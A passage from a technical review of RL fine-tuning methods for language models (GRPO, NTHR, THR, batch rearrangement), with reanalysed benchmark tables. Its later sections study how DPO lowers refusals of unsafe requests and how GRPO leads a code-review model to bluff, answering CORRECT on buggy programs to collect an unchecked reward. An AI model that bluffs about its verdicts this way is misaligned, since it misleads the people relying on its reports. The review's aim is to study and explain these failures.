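| Tokens | Length relative to full gradient | Mean angle to full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability below 0.2 | 409% | 27.8° |
| Probability above 0.8 | 50% | 42.9° |
| High entropy | 340% | 44.2° |

Part of a gradient can be longer than the whole in two ways. If the lengths are for sums over tokens, the other tokens must cancel most of the low-probability group's contribution. If they are for averages, the low-probability tokens have larger gradients than the typical token.

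For each layer, the researchers extracted the 128 main directions of the gradient from a group of tokens and of the gradient from the full update, then measured the angles between the two sets. These angles ignore sign, so a gradient and its exact opposite would have an angle of zero. A small angle therefore means that the group of tokens acts on the same features as the full update, but possibly in the opposite direction.

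The dominance of low-probability tokens also depends on how often the algorithm reuses a batch. The clipping limit is often a 20% change in a token's probability. If a token's logit rises by 0.3 while the others stay fixed, a probability of 0.05 increases by 33%, to 0.066, while a probability of 0.95 increases by only about 1%, to 0.962. Later updates on the same batch therefore clip many more improbable tokens than probable ones. When the researchers made more updates per batch with Qwen2.5-7B, the gradients of low-probability tokens collapsed and high-probability tokens became dominant.

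*Key Factors* uses this reversal to reconcile two conflicting recommendations. One is to give low-probability tokens less weight in training, which had worked with 2 updates per batch. The other is to train only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, which had worked with 16. The paper's comparisons only partly support this explanation. On an arithmetic puzzle, going from 2 to 16 updates lowered the first method's score from 65.8 to 57.4 and raised the second's from 70.6 to 73.8. But the second method was already better with 2 updates, and on questions about tables both methods scored about two points lower with 16.

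NTHR and THR do not account for clipping, so after several updates on a batch, many of the tokens with the highest scores may no longer contribute to the gradient.

### Probability, entropy and where training changes a model

Low probability and high entropy often occur together, but they are different properties. A token with a probability of 0.05 may have one alternative at 0.95, which gives an entropy of 0.20, or 19 alternatives at 0.05 each, which gives 3.00. In the first case, the model was confident but happened to sample an unlikely token. *Key Factors* finds that clipping mostly removes these low-probability, low-entropy tokens. Selecting tokens with high entropy excludes them.

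Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive how an update changes entropy itself. If it raises only the logit of one token with probability *p*, the entropy *H* rises when

$$p < e^{-H}$$

and falls when *p* is larger. The right side is the probability that each token would have if the same entropy were spread evenly over equally likely tokens. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.41. Rewarding the first token therefore makes the model more certain, and rewarding either of the others makes it less certain. Penalties have the opposite effect.

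A GRPO step changes all the logits at a position, so Wang and colleagues derive a second condition. Each token *i* gets a score $S_i = p_i(H + \ln p_i)$, and rewarding a token lowers the entropy if its score is above the probability-weighted average. In the example, the scores are 0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, with an average of 0.10, so rewarding the first token lowers the entropy, as it does under the first condition. If all sampled tokens get the same advantage, the average effect on entropy is zero, as it was for confidence in the earlier two-token example.

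This analysis, like an earlier formula by Cui and colleagues (2025), covers a token's effect only at its own position. Deng and colleagues extended the formula to other positions by multiplying it by hidden-state similarity, and argue that THR closely tracks the resulting change in entropy. Their argument assumes sharply peaked predictions in which the sampled token is the most probable one, so it is least convincing for improbable tokens, which have the largest gradients.

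In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team measured where a full training run changes a model's predictions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning, giving all three the same prefixes from the trained models' solutions to AIME problems. One version's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions, and the other's, trained with stricter limits on its updates, at more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions.

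Most of the unchanged positions had low entropy. The softmax function partly explains this. Raising a token's logit by 0.5 relative to its alternatives moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.62, but from 0.99 only to 0.994. An update could therefore shift the logits everywhere and still produce visible changes only at high-entropy positions. However, the less restricted version also changed some predictions to which the original model had assigned high probability.

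The same word could fall into either group. "The" was among the most frequent words at positions with large changes, yet at the great majority of its occurrences the prediction hardly changed. Lists of influential words, such as those for THR, may therefore be of little use for judging a particular occurrence. The changed positions matter for accuracy. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's token choices into the original model's responses gradually recovered the gains from training, and the reverse substitution removed them.

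These studies find that most of the influence and change occurs at tokens where the model is uncertain. Their findings are not independent, because gradient length and coupling both depend on the prediction error, which is small for confident tokens. THR and gradient length describe the tokens that cause an update, while *Sparse but Critical* describes the positions that training has changed. A large change at one position may come from tokens in thousands of other responses.

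### Why a large gradient need not mean a large effect

The coupling between two tokens is the product of their gradient lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Length therefore sets only an upper limit on a token's influence. A misspelled word in an incorrect response may have a very long gradient because the model assigned it a low probability. If that gradient is nearly perpendicular to those of the tokens in the correct responses, penalizing the word will barely change their probabilities. A word with a gradient a third as long can have much more influence if it recurs in every correct solution, because its small effects add up.

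Gradient length also does not indicate whether a penalty helps or hurts. In the earlier example with two possible next tokens, *a* had a probability of 0.6 and *b* a probability of 0.4, and the correct response continued with *a*. Penalizing *b* makes the correct response more probable, while penalizing *a* makes it less probable, but the gradient from penalizing *b* is 1.5 times as long. A method that weakened the tokens with the longest gradients would therefore reduce the helpful penalty first.

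## Training runs that reweight tokens or rearrange batches

If penalties on shared tokens do lasting harm, training that weakens those penalties should produce a better model. Studying a single update can't test this, because a larger gain for one batch of correct responses may not help the model solve new problems. Deng et al. and Cheng et al. therefore changed the weights of tokens or the composition of batches throughout training, then compared the finished models on mathematics tests.

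### Reducing the penalty on tokens with high NTHR

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, mostly on the harder problems in MATH. Most of the models other than the smallest trained for 40 steps of 256 prompts, about one pass through the data. Each trained model then answered every test problem once using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

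The researchers report the average score over five tests. The tests differ greatly in size: AIME 2024 has 30 problems, AMC 40, Minerva 272, MATH500 500 and OlympiadBench 675. Since the average weights them equally, one AIME problem counts as much as 22 or 23 OlympiadBench problems. The published percentages can be converted back into the number of problems solved out of 1,517, which gives a different picture:

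| Model and training data | GRPO average | NTHR average | GRPO solved | NTHR solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.72 | 12.66 | 252 | 267 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 26.96 | 28.48 | 506 | 508 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.14 | 41.94 | 695 | 696 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.80 | 39.60 | 685 | 682 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.88 | 36.30 | 636 | 617 |

NTHR has a higher average than GRPO in every row, but over all five rows it solved 2,770 problems and GRPO solved 2,774. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, solving one more AIME problem accounts for 0.67 points of the 0.8-point gain. With NTHR, the 3B model solved five more AMC problems, which raised its average by 2.5 points, and 21 fewer OlympiadBench problems, which lowered it by 0.6.

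The published tables give one score per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. Scores fluctuated during training, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the researchers report step 25 because performance declined afterwards. NTHR scored higher than GRPO at most checkpoints, which is mildly encouraging, but checkpoints from one run are not independent.

Two further runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B tested whether it matters which penalties the algorithm weakens. Positive-only training, which removes all penalties, averaged 39.84 and solved 670 problems, 25 fewer than GRPO, so the penalties seem to help. Reducing the penalty on all tokens of incorrect responses gave an average of 40.00 and solved 698 problems, slightly more than GRPO or NTHR. Deng and colleagues take the lower average as evidence that selecting tokens is necessary, but it comes from missing three more AMC problems. None of the full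 runs included the control from the single-update experiment, which spared an equal number of random tokens.

The results also depend on how much the algorithm reduces the selected penalties. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplying them by the fraction of incorrect responses in the group gave 42.66, while multiplying them by the fraction of correct responses gave 40.60, which is below GRPO's score. On the 3B model the order was reversed, with 34.68 for the incorrect fraction and 36.54 for the correct fraction. The researchers chose a formula that did reasonably well on both models, but they compared the formulas on the same five tests they used to evaluate NTHR, which probably inflates the final scores a little.

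### The THR weighting rule

THR training changes the weights of tokens in both correct and incorrect responses. For a token *m* with advantage $A_m$, the new weight is

$$A_m' = \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\mathrm{THR}_m|>\tau\,\big]\;\big(1+p\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{THR}_m)\big)\;A_m$$

The first factor gives zero weight to every token whose influence is below the threshold. The second adjusts the remaining weights by a hyperparameter *p*, usually between −0.2 and 0.2.

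In a group with 2 correct responses out of 8, an incorrect response has an advantage of −0.58. With *p* = 0.1, its tokens with positive THR get a weight of −0.64 and those with negative THR get −0.52. In a correct response, the corresponding weights are +1.91 and +1.56. Changing the sign of *p* swaps the weights in each pair.

A positive *p* gives more weight to tokens whose updates make the sampled correct responses more probable. Deng and colleagues call this exploitation and expect it to improve accuracy under greedy decoding. A negative *p* gives more weight to tokens whose updates make those responses less probable, which should leave more probability for other solutions. They call this exploration and expect it to help when the model has many attempts at a problem.

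The greedy scores below are averages over the same five tests plus AIME 2025, with the number of problems solved out of 1,547 in parentheses:

| Model | GRPO | THR, *p* = 0 | THR, *p* > 0 | THR, *p* < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 10.0 (263) | 10.9 (252) | 11.8 (259) | 12.1 (265) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 34.8 (696) | 34.8 (699) | 36.3 (710) | 36.4 (692) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.7 (852) | 43.3 (849) | 46.8 (863) | 44.0 (834) |
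| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2 (474) | 23.3 (470) | 24.4 (448) | 21.0 (437) |

Positive and negative *p* gave about the same average score on the two smaller Qwen models, although only a positive *p* should improve greedy accuracy. The number of problems solved fits the prediction better, at least for the two Qwen-Math models, which solved the most with a positive *p* and the fewest with a negative *p*. The largest gain, 4.1 points on the 7B model, comes from solving nine more AIME and AMC problems. On Llama, plain GRPO was best by both measures. The scores for Llama and the 0.5B model are the best of several checkpoints, because their accuracy fluctuated so much.

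For repeated attempts, Deng and colleagues report Pass@K, the probability that at least one of *K* sampled answers is correct. They sampled 256 answers per problem and, if *c* of them were correct, estimated it as

$$1-\binom{256-c}{K}\Big/\binom{256}{K}$$

Averaged over the two AIME tests and AMC, which have 100 problems between them, the results were:

| Model | Measure | GRPO | THR, *p* = 0 | THR, *p* > 0 | THR, *p* < 0 |
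|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pass@1 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 18.1 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Pass@256 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@1 | 28.6 | 27.8 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@256 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 80.0 |

A negative *p* was best on every line, which the theory predicted for Pass@256 but not for Pass@1. The gain at Pass@256 on the smaller model is four problems. Pass@1 is a steadier measure because it uses all 256 answers to each problem, and its results fit the theory less well. If a positive *p* made correct responses more probable, a single sampled answer should be correct more often, but Pass@1 fell by 3.2 and 2.0 points compared with GRPO. The sign of THR may predict the effect of one step well but the effect of a thousand steps poorly.

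On Llama, *p* = −0.2 raised Pass@256 from 47.2 to 57.0 and lowered Pass@1 from 13.2 to 12.1. Deng and colleagues also applied THR to GSPO, a method related to GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. With *p* = −0.1, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's Pass@256 rose from 69.5 to 73.3, but its Pass@1 rose only from 20.2 to 20.5.

The runs with *p* = 0 test whether a minority of tokens is enough for training. On the Qwen-Math models, these runs discarded more than four fifths of the tokens and roughly matched GRPO's greedy accuracy. This is good evidence that most tokens contribute little, but not that THR is needed to find the tokens that contribute more. Most high-THR tokens also have high entropy, so choosing tokens by entropy might have worked as well. For Llama and the 0.5B model, the researchers also kept the tokens in the top 20% by entropy that THR had not selected.

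### Comparisons with cheaper rules

Deng and colleagues compared THR with three methods that need no influence scores. Clip-high only raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. Cov-KL, an entropy-based method from Cui and colleagues, restrains tokens according to their effect at their own position. Pass@K training gives more weight to hard questions but treats all tokens in a response alike. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, THR with a negative *p* had a Pass@256 score of 76.7, compared with 74.4 for clip-high, 69.2 for Cov-KL and 73.3 for Pass@K training. On the 7B model, THR led Pass@K training by half a point.

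The most obvious alternative that takes little compute is to weight each token by its own probability, which none of these rules does. Because low-probability tokens tend to affect other tokens most, reducing their weight should reduce unwanted transfer. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* proposed reweighting each token's advantage this way. *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2025) developed a similar method, TR-GRPO, which multiplies each token's contribution by a weight that rises with the token's probability between fixed limits.

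On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, TR-GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 39% to 63%. Le and colleagues also ran two controls that the NTHR training runs lack. Random weights gave 41% and reversed weights, which favour improbable tokens, gave 39%, so the direction of the weighting mattered, at least on this task.

The gains in mathematics were smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on DeepScaleR, the average rose from 38.98 to 43.09. But this average counts AIME twice, once for the mean accuracy of 16 answers and once for whether any of the 16 was correct. Without the second measure, the average rose from 41.0 to 43.0. On a second dataset, excluding that measure reduces the gain from 2.7 points to about 1.0.

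Le and colleagues used different models and data from the NTHR and THR runs, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Nobody has yet compared NTHR or THR with probability weighting on the same model, so we don't know whether the sign of an influence score, which a probability lacks, helps in training.

### Keeping a prompt's responses together

Cheng and colleagues changed which responses share an update, without changing the token weights. Each of their training steps splits a batch of 1,024 responses into four mini-batches and updates the model after each one. By default, their software forms mini-batches of similar total length to spread the work evenly over the processors, so responses to the same prompt can end up in different updates.

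Splitting a group of responses across mini-batches interferes with cancellation. Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct and all 8 contain the word "therefore". Across the group, the two weights of +1.73 and the six of −0.58 cancel. But if one mini-batch contains only three incorrect responses, their weights add up to −1.73, and the update makes "therefore" less probable. A later mini-batch with the correct responses makes the word more probable again, but by then the parameters have changed, and so have the gradients and the tokens that clipping removes.

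The first remedy, query-preserved mini-batching, puts all responses to a prompt in the same mini-batch. The second, reward-balanced batching, collects responses until it can select a batch with enough correct and incorrect ones. For two of the three models, each kind had to make up half the batch, and for Qwen3-1.7B-Base at least a quarter. The averages over six mathematics tests were:

| Model | GRPO | Query-preserved | Reward-balanced | Both |
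|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The evaluation is more reliable than the one for NTHR because the AIME and AMC scores average 32 sampled answers per problem. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs, and the table again has only one score per setting.

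The gain of 7.2 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly reflects the collapse of the baseline's training. Deng and colleagues' GRPO run with the same model reached 42.7 on tests with the same names, although they used different training data and greedy decoding. The collapse may be related to response length. Cheng and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per response, while Deng and colleagues allowed 3,072, which they describe as the model's full context length for responses. Preventing a collapse is useful, but it doesn't show that the new batches improve a stable run.

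The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose by 1.7 points. The gain on AMC accounted for 1.0 of those points, while scores on AIME 2025 and Minerva each fell by a little over a point.

Reward-balanced batching discards some responses, so the model must generate more text for each update. The baseline also kept prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, because replacing them would have taken too much computing time. These prompts contribute nothing to the gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance. A baseline that replaced them would show whether balance itself helps.

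Balance over a batch doesn't guarantee cancellation within a prompt either. If the rule counts rewards, as its name suggests, a batch in which 64 prompts have only correct responses and 64 have only incorrect ones would satisfy it, even though every advantage would be zero.

Cheng and colleagues tested the cancellation hypothesis more directly by putting correct and incorrect responses in separate mini-batches to disrupt cancellation. This changed only the grouping, not the responses or their advantages. Performance dropped substantially, which could be explained by the lost cancellation or by the instability of taking a large step of pure penalties followed by one of pure rewards.

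### How much incorrect responses are worth

NTHR rests on the idea that penalizing incorrect responses does avoidable damage. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went to the opposite extreme and trained models on incorrect responses alone. They compared this with training on correct responses alone and with GRPO, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7,500 training problems in MATH:

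| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME 2025 Pass@1 | AIME 2025 Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards scaled to 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model trained only with penalties for incorrect responses scored within 0.6 points of a GRPO-trained model on MATH when given one attempt per problem. It also kept the original model's ability to find a solution within 256 attempts, which training on correct responses reduced. The most successful mixture used penalties at full strength and rewards at one tenth strength.

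Zhu and colleagues explain this with the gradient at a single position. Penalizing a token raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their probability, so the model shifts toward alternatives that were already plausible. Tokens with a probability near 1 hardly change, which protects grammar and other basic knowledge. Consistent with this explanation, entropy on test problems stayed close to the original model's when they trained on incorrect responses and dropped quickly when they trained on correct ones.

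This analysis leaves out coupling between positions, so it can't rule out that penalizing "prime" in one response lowers the probability of the same word in another. Any such effect wasn't severe enough to keep accuracy on MATH from rising by 12.5 points in training with penalties and no rewards.

The result is less surprising given that a baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update. Rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant, so apart from clipping and length normalisation, the difference between the two must come largely from limited sampling. Rewarding whichever correct response the model happened to produce makes that response more likely, so chance preferences reinforce themselves, whereas penalising a sampled response makes it rarer, so chance effects tend to correct themselves.

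None of this refutes NTHR directly, because NTHR weakens only selected penalties, and Deng and colleagues also found positive-only training worse than GRPO. The two groups also measure different things. Lazy likelihood displacement concerns the correct responses that the model sampled during training, whereas a test score also counts correct solutions that it did not sample. A penalty that moves probability from the sampled correct responses to the unsampled ones may do no harm.

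The THR runs raise a more specific doubt about which penalties to spare. In incorrect responses, a negative *p* increases the penalty on tokens with negative THR, the same kind of tokens that NTHR spares. On the five tests common to both sets of runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 41.94 with NTHR, 41.72 with *p* = −0.1 and 41.14 with GRPO. The comparison isn't clean, because THR also discards weakly influential tokens and adjusts the rewards. Still, opposite treatments of similar tokens led to almost the same small improvement, as one would expect if much of it were noise.

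The two groups do disagree about training on incorrect responses alone. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way, Pass@256 was 68.4, below GRPO's 72.5. Pass@1 was about 19.5 (the published average of 9.5 doesn't match the scores it summarises), compared with 21.3 for GRPO and 6.6 before training. Training on incorrect responses alone produced most of GRPO's improvement in Pass@1 here too, but it did not preserve the ability to solve problems in many attempts better than GRPO did.

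The different weights on incorrect responses could explain the disagreement. Deng and colleagues kept GRPO's advantages, so an incorrect response gets only −0.38 if 1 of the 8 sampled responses is correct, and zero if none are. Zhu and colleagues' objective gives every incorrect response −1, even on prompts that the model never solved. Those prompts have no sampled correct responses whose probability could fall, so penalizing incorrect responses to them has the benefits of penalties without the displacement that NTHR is designed to prevent.

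The effect of penalizing incorrect responses may also depend on the model's prior ability, because a penalty only moves probability to the model's other responses, and a weak model has fewer good ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend stronger penalties for models that already know the subject well, such as Qwen. With Qwen3-4B, penalizing incorrect responses brought Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, about the same as GRPO, while training on correct responses brought no improvement. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the weakest model they tested, Deng and colleagues measured a Pass@1 of 2.7 when training on incorrect responses alone and 4.0 with GRPO.

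## Studies of unwanted changes in behaviour

Researchers used NTHR, THR and rearranged batches to raise scores on mathematics tests. Others started from a failure, such as a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests after safety training or calls faulty programs correct. In each case, a plausible cause is that training on one response changed the probability of others, but the strength of the evidence varies. Some researchers measured this effect or removed its supposed source, while others inferred it from falling probabilities.

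### Fewer refusals after preference training

The earliest of these failures occurred in preference training with DPO, which is not a policy-gradient method. The DPO loss falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses widens, and this can happen while both log-probabilities fall. For example, if the log-probability of the preferred response goes from −10 to −12 and that of the rejected one from −11 to −20, the gap grows from 1 to 8 and the loss improves, but the preferred response becomes about a seventh as probable.

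The lost probability can go to a response with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. With Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" gained.

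"No" and "Never" follow the same prefix, so DPO moves their shared hidden state towards the output-layer row for "No" and away from the row for "Never". Suppose these rows are (2, 0) and (3, 1), and the row for "Yes" is (−2, 0). If the hidden state moves by (2, 0) − (3, 1) = (−1, −1), the score of "No" changes by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

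Changes to the output layer itself favour the preferred token, so the result depends on which effect is larger. The squeezing effect pushes probability towards tokens that were already likely, whereas this mechanism can favour any token whose output-layer row points in the right direction. In Deng and colleagues' theorem for GRPO, this mechanism corresponds to term III, which NTHR leaves out.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden states at all positions of the preferred response and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

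$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response. Its formula resembles the first-order expression for a GRPO step, $\lVert \bar g^+\rVert^2 - \langle \bar g^+, \bar g^-\rangle$, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. CHES is simpler than NTHR because it replaces every prediction-error similarity with 1. Razin and colleagues justify this by showing that these similarities were mostly positive in their models and datasets.

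The score depends heavily on the lengths of the two responses. For Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, the score would be 200 − 100 = +100 for a preferred response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 20, and 200 − 400 = −200 if the lengths were swapped.

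To test CHES, the researchers ranked the pairs in a dataset by their CHES score and trained a separate model on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. Edit distance, a measure of how much two texts differ word by word, did not predict these losses. But high-scoring pairs often had long rejected responses, so this test doesn't separate the effects of similarity and length.

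Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs were two refusals.

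After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held back from training. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The researchers estimated the coupling between the responses' gradients with CHES, rather than measuring it, and manipulated it by selecting the data. Refusal rates rose when they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses also prevented refusal rates from dropping, but raised them less.

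The CHES filter mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or both were non-refusals. Training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates, so keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal might have worked as well.

GRPO would avoid much of this problem if its reward depended only on whether a response was a refusal. In a group of 8 refusals, every response would get the same reward and therefore an advantage of zero. When both responses in a preference pair are refusals, DPO must still treat one as worse. GRPO with a graded reward model would also treat some refusals as worse, because small differences in score would give them a negative advantage.

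### Collapse in search agents

A search agent writes a query, reads the passages a search engine returns, and searches again or answers. When researchers train such agents with GRPO, the reward often rises for a while and then drops to almost zero. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, by several of the researchers who developed NTHR, attributes this collapse to lazy likelihood displacement.

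The study used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. All four models collapsed within 300 steps. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the probability of correct responses first stagnated while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability declined slowly, but the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable. After step 120, the probability fell sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, and the reward began to drop.

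The slow decline in response probabilities is ambiguous because training logs usually record the probabilities of the responses sampled at each step, which fall whenever the model's wording becomes more varied. Measuring the same responses before and after a single update avoids this problem. One GRPO step from checkpoints at steps 120 to 140 lowered the probability of the existing correct responses on more than half the questions tested.

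By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the first search of a correct response. The researchers counted these searches as correct. The first action also lost probability faster than the second, and the model eventually began to write nonsense before searching.

As in the single-update experiments, shared text alone can't explain a fall in probability. These runs sampled 5 responses per question. If 1 is correct, it has an advantage of +2 and each incorrect response has −0.5. If 60% of the incorrect responses write the same query as the correct one, the penalties on that query add up to −1.2 on average, which leaves a net weight of +0.8. For the query's probability to fall, the incorrect responses must also have larger gradients.

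They probably did, because incorrect responses were less probable than correct ones after step 80, and improbable tokens have larger prediction errors. Search results may add to this effect because they differ from text the model would write itself, and the model's own tokens became less probable with each additional round of searching.

The researchers propose that the decline then reinforces itself in what they call a death spiral. Lower probabilities mean larger prediction errors, which strengthen the coupling between shared tokens. But the effect of rewards grows in the same way, so this loop can speed up a decline but doesn't explain how it started.

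Their remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the loss when a search or answer in a correct response becomes less probable, meaning that the log-probability changes of its tokens sum to less than zero. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the decreases, ignoring any increases. For example, changes of −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1 sum to −0.1, so the penalty is proportional to 0.3, but if the two increases were +0.2 each, the sum would be positive and there would be no penalty.

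The LLDS penalty targets side effects quite directly. The runs made two updates per batch, each on a different half. If training uses each response only once, LLDS has no effect on the first update, because no probability has changed yet. Any fall in probability it detects during the second update must come from training on other responses.

The average percentages of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering datasets were:

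| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 33.6 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 35.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.6 | 48.3 |

The GRPO scores come from an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse, which makes the comparison fairer to GRPO. A variant of LLDS with a weaker penalty on final answers raised the 3B base model's score to 44.0. That is 41% above GRPO, although the paper reports 45.2%. The variant also increased searches per question from one to more than two, which probably explains much of its improvement over ordinary LLDS.

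On the instruction-tuned 3B model, GRPO training collapsed around step 200. Adding the penalty with a weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse by about 20 steps, while a weight of 0.2 kept training stable for at least 500 steps.

The researchers measured the fall in probability but inferred that incorrect responses caused it. Repeating the single updates with positive-only training would test that inference directly. The success of LLDS is weaker evidence, because the penalty counteracts a fall in the probability of correct responses whatever caused it. It also protects responses with an advantage of zero, including wrong ones from groups with no correct response. Limiting how much the model changes in one batch could stabilise training for reasons unrelated to displacement.

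### Bluffing about programs

NTHR and THR measure influence only between responses to the same prompt. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a side effect that training on one prompt has on responses to others. The model reads a Python function and its specification, then either answers CORRECT or answers BUGGY and gives an input on which the function fails.

Running a function can confirm a counterexample, but no number of tests can prove that the function is correct. The reward is therefore *r* for a valid counterexample, zero for an invalid one, and a fixed *b* for answering CORRECT, without any check. Answering CORRECT for a buggy function is a bluff, and it also receives *b*.

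On a buggy program, a bluff always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, where *p* is the model's success rate at finding counterexamples. Training should therefore favour honest attempts if *pr* is greater than *b*. After some supervised training on the task, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had a success rate of 0.735. With *b* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.51, an honest attempt earned 0.375 on average, 25% more than a bluff. But after 20 GRPO steps, the model called only 1% of buggy programs buggy, down from 66%.

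This happens because of the correct programs in the training data. On those programs, GRPO rewards the answer CORRECT and penalizes BUGGY, as it should. The model uses the same parameters to judge every program, so this training also makes it more likely to call buggy programs correct.

To calculate the effect, let *h* be the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a given program. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a group of *n* responses pushes the log-odds of BUGGY by an average amount proportional to

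$$(n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(\mu_B - \mu_C)$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ are the average rewards for the two verdicts on that program. The difference is *pr* − *b* for a buggy program and −*b* for a correct one. The factor *h*(1 − *h*) is largest when the model is undecided, because a group in which all responses give the same verdict has nothing to compare.

To first order, the push reaches another program in proportion to the inner product of the two programs' log-odds gradients. Bottman and Oblomkov replace these inner products with two averages, one for pairs of buggy programs and one for pairs with one program of each kind. Adding up all the pushes then gives the condition for a step to make the model more honest on buggy programs:

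$$\tilde p\,\frac{r}{b} > 1 + \kappa \quad\text{with}\quad \kappa = \frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards buggy programs on which the model is undecided. $W_t$ and $W_o$ are the sums of *h*(1 − *h*) over the buggy and the correct programs, respectively. The coupling *s* is the average inner product between a buggy and a correct program, divided by that between two buggy programs. On a correct program, BUGGY earns *c* less than CORRECT, and in the code task *c* equals *b*. Thus κ measures how strongly training on the correct programs pushes the model towards bluffing on the buggy ones.

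Before reinforcement learning, *s* was 0.89 for the Qwen model and 0.99 for a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. A step on a correct program therefore moved the verdict on buggy programs almost as much as a step on another buggy program did. The resulting values of κ were 0.92 for Qwen and 0.98 for Phi-3.5-mini. For Qwen, $\tilde p$ was 0.67, so the left side of the condition was 0.67 × 0.51 / 0.3 = 1.14, below the required 1.92.

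This pull weakens as training continues. A correct program adds 0.25 to $W_o$ when the model calls it correct half the time, but only about 0.01 when the model calls it correct 99% of the time. Once the model almost always gives the same verdict on each correct program, κ is close to zero and training favours honesty again, provided the model still makes some honest attempts. In the run described above, the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy recovered to 39% by step 100.

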